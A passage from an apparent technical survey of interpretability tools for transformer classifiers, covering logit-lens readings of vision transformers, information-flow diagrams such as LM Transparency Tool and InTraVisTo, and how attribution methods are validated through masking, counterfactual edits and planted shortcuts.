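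Five participants said the patch-level display helped them understand attention. Three singled out the logit lens, and one said that watching the prediction evolve "made the depth make sense". Some couldn't tell which parts of the screen were clickable. The students liked the tool, but the study had no comparison group and no questions with known answers, so we can't tell whether they understood the model better afterwards. Several students took the curves to show the meaning building up gradually in the intermediate layers, an interpretation that later experiments put in doubt.

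An earlier tool for specialists relies more on intervention. In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) remove one attention head at a time and record how much the true class's probability changes and how far the [CLS] vector moves within that layer. The two measures can disagree because later heads may compensate for a missing one. Removing a head in the middle of the model can therefore change [CLS] noticeably but have almost no effect on the label.

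### The layer where the right class first appears

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) derive a measurement from the class curves in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. "Adversarial" here means ordinary image damage, not attacks designed to fool the model. They fine-tuned copies of ViT-B/16 on blurred or noisy photographs, with 10,000 images for each type and strength of corruption. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. Training on either type of corruption barely changed accuracy on the other.

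For each image, Gao and colleagues applied the head to [CLS] after every layer and recorded the first layer at which the right class had the highest logit. On corrupted images, this layer was earlier on average in the fine-tuned models than in the original, and the shift was larger for blur than for noise. The models trained on the strongest corruption also gave the right class a higher probability from the middle or later layers onwards. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning lets the model recognise a corrupted image at an earlier layer.

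The measure has two weaknesses. It includes only images for which the right class leads at some layer, so the averages for different models may cover different images. It also records when the class first leads, not whether it stays ahead. The husky in the example above would count as recognised at layer 8, even though the model mislabels it.

Fine-tuning might also have changed how well the middle layers fit the classification head. If their vectors became more like the final ones, the class would appear in the lens at an earlier layer, even if the middle layers had contained the same information before fine-tuning. Training a probe on each layer, before and after fine-tuning, would help separate these explanations.

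### When the head misreads a layer

A physics classifier shows a mismatch between a layer and the head. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer that decides whether a spray of particles came from a top quark. They scored each layer by AUC, the chance that a random top-quark example ranks above a random example of the other class, so guessing gives 0.5.

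| After | Logit lens | Probe trained on that layer |
|---|---|---|
| First particle layer | 0.366 | 0.971 |
| Second | 0.541 | 0.974 |
| Third | 0.801 | 0.976 |
| Fourth | 0.111 | 0.977 |
| First class layer | 0.973 | 0.976 |

The probes find nearly all the information four layers before the first class layer, although the lens suggests that the model makes its decision in a single step in that layer. At the fourth particle layer, the lens ranks the examples almost backwards, so reversing its scores would give 0.889. Rai and Ganguly conclude that the next layer mostly turns existing information into a form the head can use.

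This architecture makes the problem worse because its class token enters only after the particle layers. Before that point, the lens readings come from an average of particle vectors, which the head was never trained on. In an ordinary vision transformer, [CLS] is present from the start, but the head is still trained only on its final vector.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes how to remedy this by training a small correction for each layer so that the layer's reading predicts the model's final output. In the language model GPT-Neo, the uncorrected lens systematically favoured some words over others until the very end of the network. ViT-Explainer's designers cite this paper as the source of their lens but apply the final head without the correction.

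### Patch maps that point the wrong way

In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested the assumption that patches on an object should score highest for the object's class. For each image, they compared the average correct-class logit of the object's patches with that of the background patches. A model's alignment score is the share of images in which the object's patches have the higher average. They call a model aligned if this share is at least two thirds and inverted if it is below one third.

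Of 25 image classifiers, 19 were aligned, two fell in between and four were inverted. The table gives some examples.

| Model | Alignment score | Accuracy on the same images |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 97.5% | 89.1% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |

The inverted models classify about as well as the others. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ in training have opposite maps, and all the tested models that learned to match images with captions, including CLIP, had inverted maps. The pattern can also depend on the class. In the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-L/14, the maps were inverted for animals but showed no clear pattern for other objects.

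Suppose that, in a simplified inverted model, a patch on an elephant stores −2 for "elephant", and the value matrix multiplies this by −1 when [CLS] attends to the patch. [CLS] then receives +2, as if the patch had stored +2 and the matrix had left it unchanged. The label is the same in both cases, but in the inverted model a map of the patches shows a strongly negative score where the elephant is.

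Schaffer and colleagues prove a more general version for a one-layer transformer. The same optimal classifier, with identical logits for every input, can have aligned maps, inverted maps or maps that come arbitrarily close to showing no difference. The training loss depends only on the output, so it is the same in every case. In experiments on artificial images, changing only the random seed sometimes changed which type of map a model had.

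The result doesn't refute the work of Vilas and colleagues, because the standard versions of ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 that they used are all strongly aligned. But their interpretation needs to be checked before it is applied to another classifier, as Schaffer and colleagues recommend. Schaffer and colleagues tested patches, so their results don't directly undermine ViT-Explainer's curves for [CLS].

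### Whether the model uses an early class

Even a correct reading of a middle layer doesn't show whether later layers depend on it. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model uses, and that later layers may overwrite the leading answer.

*Lab Note*, a January 2026 post about five pre-trained vision transformers, tests this by running a batch of 128 images up to a chosen layer, randomly reassigning the [CLS] vectors among the images, and then running the remaining layers. The patches stay where they are, so an image of a husky might continue with the [CLS] vector of a teapot. If the model needed the information about the husky in the original [CLS] vector, its accuracy should fall sharply.

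In all five models, probes found progressively more class information in [CLS] in later layers, but shuffling had little effect on accuracy until the last layers. For a standard ViT-B/16, which takes its label from [CLS] alone, accuracy then fell to chance, so the shuffling worked. Some of the other models also use averaged patches or an extra token for the label. Where possible, the experimenter switched these off and repeated the test. The CLIP version used only averaged patches, so it was unsurprising that shuffling had little effect on it.

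The post also applied the final head to ViT-B/16's [CLS] vectors. At layer 5, the correct class ranked first for only about 10% of images, but the average identifiability score was about 0.95. The class already ranked high at a depth where the model could still label the image correctly with the whole vector removed.

The experiment does not fully support the post's conclusion that the model never uses the early information in [CLS]. The patches contain much the same information, and later layers can read it again. Shuffling therefore shows that the model can do without the early contents of [CLS], but the intact model may still use them.

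Huang and Chang (2025) found a similar result in a more targeted experiment, described in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count shapes and ran it on pairs of images, such as one with two shapes and a copy with one removed. They then replaced the [CLS] vector for one image with the vector for the other. A probe could read the count from [CLS] with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing the vector changed the model's answer only when they did it in the final layers.

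The patches showed the opposite mismatch. In the middle layers, moving the vector of a shape that appeared in both images could change the count, although probes predicted the count poorly from such patches. In the final layers, probes predicted it with over 90% accuracy, but moving the patch vectors had no effect. The researchers tested one model on an artificial task, using only 20 pairs of images. Still, the result agrees with the shuffling experiment on [CLS], despite the different intervention.

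Given these results, the husky's lead at layer 8 may have been a by-product of what the patches contained at that depth, before the label was determined, rather than an early classification that later layers reversed. Replacing the [CLS] vector at layer 8 would test this. If the label stayed "wolf" whichever vector was inserted, it would not depend on the early lead. Similarly, the earlier recognition that Gao and colleagues found may reflect better patch vectors rather than an earlier decision in [CLS].

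### Does the final vector draw on many layers?

An April 2026 result seems to point the other way. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained a substitute for the feed-forward networks in two CLIP models. At each layer $i$, it converts a token's vector into a code $z_i$ in which most entries are zero. It then predicts the feed-forward output at layer $j$ from the codes of that layer and all earlier ones:

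$$\hat y_j=\sum_{i\le j}z_iW_{i\to j},\qquad s_i=\frac{(z_iW_{i\to j})\cdot\hat y_j}{\lVert\hat y_j\rVert^2}$$

The scores $s_i$ add up to 1 and give each source layer's share of the prediction. For patches, most of the total score went to the layer itself. For [CLS], it was spread over many layers, and several early ones scored at least as high as the last. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the final [CLS] vector gathers information from throughout the model.

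They checked the scores by removing parts of the prediction for the last layer. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs from 100 classes, removing the highest-scoring source layer lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four left it at 80.6%. The evidence was weaker on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, removing the top layer lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 59.7%, and keeping only the top four lowered it almost as much, to 60.0%. On COCO, neither change made much difference.

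This is compatible with the shuffling result, because an early layer can supply much of the final [CLS] vector without helping to tell one image from another. [CLS] starts out the same for every image, so its early vectors probably have a large part in common. Suppose they are (5, 0.1) for a husky and (5, −0.1) for a teapot. Shuffling changes only the small second entry, but the transcoder can attribute a large contribution to the layer because of the 5.

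The transcoder also leaves out attention, the only way information moves from the patches to [CLS]. Its scores describe how well earlier codes predict a feed-forward output, and the removal test changes that prediction, not the earlier layers themselves. Chatzoudis and colleagues classify with CLIP's final [CLS] vector, whereas the CLIP model in the shuffling experiment took its label from averaged patches, so the results of that experiment may not apply to their model. Shuffling the [CLS] vectors in the transcoder study's models would show whether the early layers that receive credit also affect the label.

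## Flow diagrams for language models used as classifiers: LM Transparency Tool and InTraVisTo

A generative language model acts as a classifier when a user prompts it for a label word. Given "Review: The plot is not good. Sentiment:", it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the user compares the logits of "positive" and "negative". LM Transparency Tool and InTraVisTo diagram how such a model builds the vector from which it computes those logits. Both tools were built for next-token prediction in general, and neither was tested on a classification task.

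### A label as the next token

*BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for text classification without task-specific training, describes a common procedure. Each of the $K$ labels gets a symbol that is a single token, such as a letter, and the model runs once on the prompt. If $z_k$ is the logit of label $k$'s symbol at the last position, then

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}},\qquad \ln\frac{p_{\text{neg}}}{p_{\text{pos}}}=z_{\text{neg}}-z_{\text{pos}}$$

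*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) uses the same restricted softmax for yes-or-no questions about images. All the logits come from the last token's final vector, which serves the same role as [CLS] in BERT. One can also ignore the vocabulary and train a linear head on that vector, as *Dual-Tuned Experts* (2026) describes for models such as Llama 3.

The wording of the prompt affects what a trace shows. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) replaces label names with capital letters, which makes every label a single token. But Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, found strong evidence that models answer multiple-choice questions with lettered options in two steps, first finding the position of the right option and then retrieving its letter. A trace from "B" may therefore lead to the list of options before the review. If the prompt contains solved examples, the trace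 may lead to those. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) found that the label words in such examples gather information in early layers, which the model uses in later layers to make its prediction.

### Information flow routes

LM Transparency Tool draws graphs with a method that Ferrando and Voita (2024) developed for language models in *Information Flow Routes*. Like the Attention Flows tool, it works backwards from the output and applies a threshold. However, it measures contributions instead of attention weights, and it includes the residual connection and the feed-forward network.

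The graph has two nodes per token in each layer, one for the vector after attention and one for the vector after the feed-forward network. The vector after attention is the sum of the token's vector from before attention and one term for every head and every token that the head reads. The vector after the feed-forward network is the sum of the network's output and the vector that entered it. Under ALTI's distance rule, the contribution of term $z_j$ to a sum $y=z_1+\dots+z_m$ is proportional to $\max(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-z_j\rVert_1)$, and the contributions to each sum add up to 1.

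The trace starts from the last token's final vector. At each node it keeps the links whose contribution exceeds a threshold $\tau$, then repeats this for the vectors those links come from, until it reaches the input.

ALTI multiplies contributions across layers, but this method only compares each link's contribution at its own node with the threshold. A route in the graph can therefore carry almost nothing to the output. For example, three links in a row with contributions of 0.05 all pass a threshold of 0.04, although their product is about 0.0001.

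The opposite error can also occur if weak links are removed separately for each head before the heads are added up, as Ferrando and Voita did in their experiments. If "not" contributed 0.03 through each of 12 heads, its total would be 0.36, but a threshold of 0.04 would remove all of it. They report no significant differences from adding up the heads first, and they used thresholds as low as 0.01 for Llama 2.

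The method needs only one run of the model, which makes it fast enough for an interactive tool. Ferrando and Voita processed a batch of 50 prompts in 5 seconds, compared with a published time of 8 minutes for a method that intervenes on one link at a time.

### From the whole graph to one head or neuron

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) displays these routes in a browser. For the film review, a user would enter the prompt and click the triangle above the final colon, the position where the model predicts the label. The tool then draws the routes to that position, with lines for attention and squares for feed-forward networks. The user can adjust the threshold to make the graph denser or sparser.

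Clicking on a line shows which head contributed most to it. The user can then compare that head's attention map with its contribution map. The attention map shows the head's weights, which sum to 1 for each reading token. The contribution map shows how much the head passed on, and these values sum only to the head's importance. A head that attends strongly to a full stop may therefore have a nearly blank contribution map.

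Clicking on a square lists the neurons that contributed most at that step. The user can select a neuron or head and see which vocabulary tokens its output promotes or suppresses, using the same projection as the logit lens. In one example, with a prompt about a war that began in 1732, a feed-forward network in layer 10 of the model OPT-125m promotes numbers above 32, which would give a plausible end date. In a sentiment prompt, a user would look for a head or neuron that promotes "negative" and suppresses "positive".

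The LM Transparency Tool supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and users can add other models. Tufanov and colleagues tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters.

### How InTraVisTo divides the flow

*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) shows the amount of flow through each link instead of applying a threshold. It draws a Sankey diagram, in which the width of each band represents a quantity. The flow starts from the predicted token at the top and is divided among the components below.

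The shares depend on vector lengths. Let $x$ be a token's vector before the layer, $\delta_{\text{att}}$ what attention adds to it, $x'$ the result, and $\delta_{\text{ff}}$ what the feed-forward network then adds. The shares of attention and the feed-forward network are

$$a=\frac{\lVert\delta_{\text{att}}\rVert}{\lVert\delta_{\text{att}}\rVert+\lVert x\rVert},\qquad f=\frac{\lVert\delta_{\text{ff}}\rVert}{\lVert\delta_{\text{ff}}\rVert+\lVert x'\rVert}$$

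The residual connection gets the rest in each case. Suppose that a flow of 1 reaches the final colon of the review prompt at some layer. If $\delta_{\text{ff}}$ has length 2 and $x'$ has length 6, the feed-forward band gets 2/8 = 0.25 and the residual band gets 0.75. Both bands start from $x'$, so the full flow of 1 arrives there. If $\delta_{\text{att}}$ has length 3 and $x$ has length 5, attention gets 3/8 = 0.375. The tool divides this by the attention weights, averaged over the heads. With weights of 0.6 for "good", 0.3 for "not" and 0.1 for the colon itself, the flow into the layer below is:

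| Destination | Calculation | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.375 × 0.6 | 0.2250 |
| not | 0.375 × 0.3 | 0.1125 |
| colon, through attention | 0.375 × 0.1 | 0.0375 |
| colon, through the residual connection | 1 − 0.375 | 0.6250 |

The four amounts add up to 1. Each token then sums what it receives from the layer above and divides the total in the same way.

Continuing the calculation down to the input is equivalent to rollout with a measured residual share instead of a fixed half. It may therefore have the same preference for early tokens that *RIFT* found in decoders, although that experiment tested only the fixed half. Lengths are also a poor guide when vectors cancel. For example, an attention update of length 3 gets 0.375 of the flow whether it reinforces the old vector or points directly against it.

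Dividing the attention band by attention weights adds another error, because the weights don't reflect the value vectors. Ferrando and Voita found that the first full stop in a text often acts like the start-of-text token in Llama 2, and they show a head in which later tokens split their attention between the two. The diagram would give such a full stop a wide band even if little information flowed from it.

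Users can choose an alternative measure that gives more flow to a source whose predicted words resemble those of the resulting vector. They can also limit the diagram to the strongest attention links. A full diagram of a 32-layer model is very tall, so Brunello and colleagues print only the top five layers of their example. Five layers are not enough to trace a label back to the words of a review.

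### Naming the nodes

A band shows how much flows between two nodes but not what the vectors contain. Katz and Belinkov's *VISIT* (2023) projects hidden states, value vectors and neurons onto GPT-2's vocabulary and labels each node with the top-scoring token. A node's colour depends on how highly the model's final answer ranks in its projection. To keep the graph readable, the tool shows only the links with the highest attention or activation scores.

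For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", the two largest heads in one attention block are labeled "Yamato" and "cities". The probability of "Tokyo" rises from below 1% before the block to 25% after it. The labels help a user see how a Japanese theme and the idea of a city might combine into the answer, which the bands alone would not suggest.

Showing only the top word can also hide the relevant one. In another example, the right answer is "Mary", but an attention block's output is labeled "John", and "Mary" comes second with about 2%. After the model adds this output to the residual connection, "Mary" has almost 93%. For a classifier, it would be more useful to show every node's scores for the competing class labels, even if neither is the top word.

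InTraVisTo also labels its nodes, with the most probable tokens for the vector and for what the node added. In models with separate matrices for reading words in and writing them out, it blends the two. At layer $l$ of $L$, the default decoder is

$$W^{(l)}=\left(1-\frac lL\right)W_{\text{in}}^{\top}+\frac lL\,W_{\text{out}}$$

This makes early layers more readable, but the decoder changes with depth even if the vector doesn't. The output matrix has a weight of 0.25 at layer 8 of 32 and 0.75 at layer 24. A label might therefore change from an input word to a predicted word partly because the decoder changed.

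### What evidence supports the diagrams

Tufanov and colleagues illustrate their tool with examples but report no user study or accuracy test. The evidence for its graphs comes from Ferrando and Voita, who compared their routes with circuits, the small sets of components that earlier researchers had linked to particular tasks using activation patching. This method replaces an internal vector with one from a different input and measures the effect on the output.

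One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of heads from the known circuit, plus several that were active for almost any sentence. The latter disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for similar sentences with three different names. The overlap with the known circuit supports the method, but they made no interventions themselves. Katz and Belinkov also found that their graph for this task matched the known heads, and they did no causal tests either. They warn that the graph could mislead users because it leaves out less active neurons, which may still matter.

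In one example, Brunello and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to reverse 13843234, and it answered 43234381, with the 8 and the last 3 in the wrong order. InTraVisTo showed an "8" in the output of a late feed-forward network, around layer 29, at the position where the model wrongly predicted 3. That network had 1.7% of the flow, while the others in its layer had at least 1.8%. Brunello and colleagues suggest that the model computed the right digit but failed to carry it forward.

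The tool lets users test such ideas by replacing one word's component of a hidden state with another's. Inserting an "8" before the error made the model produce 432348313, which has the two digits in the right order but an extra 3 at the end. This shows that the altered vector can change the answer, but not that the original network failed because its flow was too small. A difference of 0.1 percentage points is weak evidence for that explanation.

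Mueller and colleagues provide an independent test that includes multiple-choice questions with lettered answers, a task similar to classification. For different numbers of links, they kept the highest-scoring ones, replaced the rest with values from a counterfactual prompt, and measured how much of the difference between two answers' logits remained. The table shows the average distance from the full model's behaviour, so 0 is best. The last column uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each link.

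| Questions | Model | Random links | Information flow routes | Patching estimated with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Colours | Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Colours | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Easy science | Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Easy science | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Hard science | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

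The routes usually beat random links, but often only slightly. The patching method had an advantage because it used the counterfactual prompts and the logit difference to choose its links, while the routes used neither. The result still matters for classification, because a person who asks why a model chose one label over another wants to explain the difference between their logits.

Yu and Xia (2026), in *Harmonic Circuit*, report a more favourable result for two models that write music as text. They computed contributions with Ferrando and Voita's method, then used another algorithm to select the strongest links leading to the root of a tune's final chord. Removing these links, which were fewer than 6% of all links between tokens, destroyed most of the models' ability to predict the right root, even when the choice was limited to the 12 possible roots. Removing the same number of random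 links had almost no effect, but this is a weak baseline because most random links probably carry little information. Removing the links with the largest attention weights would have been a stronger comparison.

### Starting from the difference between two labels

Both tools start from the last token's whole vector. Much of that vector may not affect which label is chosen, because the model must also predict that a label comes next. For example, an update that raises the logits of "positive" and "negative" equally leaves their probabilities unchanged under the restricted softmax.

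For example, suppose the output weights are (3, 1) for "negative" and (3, −1) for "positive", so their difference is (0, 2). We leave out normalisation and treat the final vector, (7, 1), as a single sum of three updates:

| Update | Vector | Contribution by the distance rule | Effect on "negative" minus "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | (6, 0) | 86% | 0 |
| Attention to "not" | (0, 1.5) | 7% | +3 |
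| Attention to "good" | (1, −0.5) | 7% | −1 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the graph would omit both words that determine the answer and keep only the feed-forward network, which adds 18 to both logits and so favours neither label. InTraVisTo, which uses lengths, would also give the feed-forward network the widest band.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) poses the more useful question for language models, which is why a model predicted one token instead of another. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, answer it with a method called ALTI-Logit. Let $d$ be the output weights of "negative" minus those of "positive". If $o^{(l)}$ is the feed-forward update at the last position in layer $l$, $t^{(l)}_j$ is what attention brings there from position $j$, and $x^{(0)}$ is the last token's starting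 vector, then, apart from biases,

$$z_{\text{neg}}-z_{\text{pos}}=x^{(0)}\cdot d+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(o^{(l)}\cdot d+\sum_j t^{(l)}_j\cdot d\Big)$$

The final normalisation fits this formula if we hold its standard deviation constant and include its scaling in $d$. If the model has a trained classification head, the head's class weights replace the output weights.

Each term has a sign, as in DecompX, but corresponds to a position rather than an input word. ALTI-Logit therefore divides each attention term among the words already mixed into that position. If two positions add 10 and 4 to the difference, and "not" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, "not" gets 5 + 1 = 6. ALTI-Logit keeps the feed-forward updates at the last position separate rather than assigning them to words.

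Ferrando and colleagues tested this on grammatical choices such as "has" or "have". Their method ranked the word that determines the correct form higher than gradient methods did, and higher than deletion, which removes each word and measures the change. This shows that their method agrees with grammar. But deletion measures an actual effect on the model and ranked that word lower, which is a reason not to treat agreement with grammar as faithfulness to the model.

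A version of LM Transparency Tool for classifiers could rank the updates at the last position by the size of their effect on the label difference, then follow the usual routes from there. With more than two labels, the user would choose which pair to compare. The routes below the first step would still not depend on the labels. If "not" has turned the vector at "good" into evidence for "negative", ALTI-Logit attributes support for "negative" to both words, in proportion to their shares of that vector. The user would have to replace "good" and measure the change in the label difference to find out whether the word itself supports "negative".

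## How the tools are validated

Replacing "good" and measuring the change in the label checks whether an explanation matches the classifier. Even if it does, the picture on the screen may misrepresent the scores, and the user may draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate picture. Each of these errors needs its own kind of test:

| Question | Tests that can answer it | Evidence that can't |
|---|---|---|
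| Does the method match the model? | Masking words, planting a shortcut, blocking a route | Users' opinions |
| Does the picture match the method? | Comparing the display with the stored scores, running the code on cases with a known result | Masking tests of the scores |
| Does the user judge better with the tool? | Questions with known answers, with and without the tool | Ratings of clarity or helpfulness |

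### The objection to masking

Most evidence that a method matches the model comes from masking tests. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, study the two usual versions. Comprehensiveness, like AOPC, measures how much removing the highest-ranked words lowers the predicted probability. Sufficiency measures how much keeping only those words lowers it, so a low value is good.

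A classifier trained on whole reviews has no training data on reviews with words missing. Earlier researchers worried that a tester therefore can't tell whether the prediction changed because information was missing or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues think this objection is too weak, since for a given trained model the replacement clearly caused the change. They object instead that people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its data, when on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

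They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves a bare mask token, which never appeared in that training. Suppose two copies of the model both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one happens to give the mask token 0.90 and the other 0.30. The importance of "superb" is then 0.05 in the first copy and 0.65 in the second.

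Hase and colleagues trained additional BERT models on ordinary texts together with copies in which 50% to 95% of the words were masked. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average, but the explanation scores changed considerably. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, they compared LIME, which fits a simple linear model to predictions on altered copies of the input, with Anchors, which searches for words that keep the prediction the same when other words change. Anchors had better sufficiency on the ordinary models (11.9 points against 20.0, where lower is better), but LIME did better on the models trained with masked texts (27.1 against 31.0).

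In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 methods on a convolutional image classifier and found that the ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. The ranking showed the same instability on a vision transformer.

The problem arises even in a linear model. Suppose the score is $3x_1+x_2$ and the inputs are 1 and 5. Setting the first input to zero lowers the score by 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5, so the second matters more. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 changes the score by an average of 1.5 for the first input and 0.5 for the second, so the first matters more. Gradient×input matches the ranking from zeroing, and the plain gradient matches the ranking from noise, so which method scores better depends on how the test changes the inputs. Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

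The study also examined insertion, which starts from an empty picture and restores the highest-ranked regions first. Its rankings were much more stable, but 80% of the score came from pictures far from the training data, so stable rankings are weak evidence that the test is sound.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) makes the more basic objection that masking one token at a time is itself a way of scoring tokens, so a masking test measures how closely two attribution methods agree. This goes too far, because the change in the output is a real effect on the model. But it is only one kind of effect, and a method can be designed to produce it. In the experiments by Hase and colleagues, trying random selections of words and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, so a method can get a good masking score without any information about the model's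 layers.

### Better replacements and their limits

The usual way to make altered text less foreign to the model is to choose a less disruptive replacement for the removed words. Hase and colleagues compared five replacements on ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, for two datasets. They removed the same random words each time and assumed that accuracy would fall least when the text was least foreign to the model. It fell least when they used BERT-style mask tokens or changed the attention mask so that no token could attend to the removed ones. The better of these two beat the next-best replacement by up to 5.5 percentage points.

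BERT's pre-training uses the mask token, but it selects only 15% of the tokens for prediction, whereas some masking tests hide as many as 90%. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use the mask token at all. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) considers a masking test valid only if the model's training included masked contexts.

Another reply is to average the prediction over plausible replacements. For "The plot is not good", a second model might replace the last word with "good" with probability 0.6 and "bad" with probability 0.4. If the classifier gives "negative" 0.95 with "good" and 0.20 with "bad", the average is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65, and "good" has an importance of 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30. If the second model instead proposed "good" with probability 0.9, the importance would be about 0.08, although the classifier hadn't changed. In the comparison of five replacements,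 averaging was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best. That gap may overstate how strange the texts were, because a fluent replacement can reverse the meaning of a review, and accuracy then falls because the classifier correctly changes its prediction.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested explanations by having a language model edit the highest-ranked tokens to change the label. They let this editor change 10% of the tokens at first, then 10% more at a time, up to half the text. They rated an explanation as better if the editor needed fewer tokens to change the label. They compared three such editors with four simpler replacement methods on two versions of the language model Gemma-2b.

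For the version fine-tuned as a classifier, all seven replacements gave similar rankings of the attribution methods. For an instruction-tuned version used without further training, only the three editors agreed well with one another. Based on the probability this version assigned to the text, 93% to 99% of inputs with mask tokens were abnormal, compared with 63% to 81% of inputs altered through the attention mask and 1% to 11% of the editors' texts.

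Masking words to test a tool can produce text unlike what the model saw in training. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found almost no abnormal inputs for a fine-tuned model, even when half the words were mask tokens. They attribute this to fine-tuning, which makes a model less sensitive to unusual text. This suggests that the objection to masking matters most for prompted language models and less for fine-tuned classifiers. However, even when masked text doesn't register as abnormal, the model's training may not have determined its answer.

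Training on masked texts solves more of the problem, since it nearly eliminated the differences between replacements in the BERT experiments. However, it produces a different classifier, which may rely on different words than the classifier the user wanted to understand. Hase and colleagues also concede that it isn't guaranteed to remove the influence of the random seed.

Even with a perfect replacement for removed tokens, the standard tests would leave much of a tool's display unchecked. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) points out that these tests either remove a token entirely or keep all of it, regardless of its relative importance. A tool that gives "not" 0.9 and "good" 0.1 therefore gets the same result as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49.

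### Planting a shortcut

If we know in advance which words a classifier relies on, we can check an explanation directly. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, create this situation by planting a rule in the training data:

1. Choose a rule that links invented tokens to a label. In the simplest rule, the token "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1. In a harder one, these tokens count only if a third token is also present. In another, both appear and their order decides the label.
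2. Insert the tokens at random positions in copies of real texts, and label the copies by the rule. Add them to the original data, which makes the training set 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first model should be almost always right, and the second should be right half the time.
5. Rank the tokens with each attribution method and compare the top of the ranking with the planted tokens.

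The fourth step justifies treating the planted tokens as the right answer. BERT models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on the artificial test sets, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so the rest of the text did not help predict these labels. The planted rule lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points.

The main measure is precision. For a rule with two tokens, it is the share of the two top-ranked tokens that belong to the rule, averaged over the test texts. If a method ranks "#0" and "superb" highest but only one of them belongs to the rule, its precision on that text is 0.5. The table gives the results for BERT on SST-2 and IMDB.

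| Method | SST-2, one token | SST-2, token in context | SST-2, ordered pair | IMDB, one token | IMDB, token in context | IMDB, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, mean of the entries | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient×input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
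| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The top two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they reduce each token's vector to one number. The vector (3, −3) has a length of about 4.2 but a mean of zero, so averaging can erase a strong effect. The best method also depends on the architecture. On LSTMs, gradient×input found the single planted token every time, while gradient length had a precision of only about 0.5 on most of the two-token rules.

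LIME usually did better when its altered copies used the unknown-word token instead of the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because fine-tuning adjusts the unknown-word token but not the mask token, which is another reason to be cautious about masking tests on BERT.

The rewriting test gives some support to these results because it also favored gradient length, with a different model and no planted words. On SST-2, one editor had to change an average of 33.4% of the tokens when they were chosen by gradient length, compared with 45.7% for integrated gradients and 44.6% for a random choice.

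Still, a planted token is easier to find than most of the evidence in a real review, because its meaning never varies and it determines the label alone or with one other token. A method that finds "#0" may miss how "not" changes "good". Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment once, on two-class English texts, and didn't include rollout, ALTI, DecompX or any other method that traces contributions through the layers. Repeating the experiments with those methods would reveal more about them than another masking comparison.

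The known answer also covers only which words the model uses. The experimenters know that the model uses "#0", but they don't know which layers carry it to [CLS].

### Blocking a route

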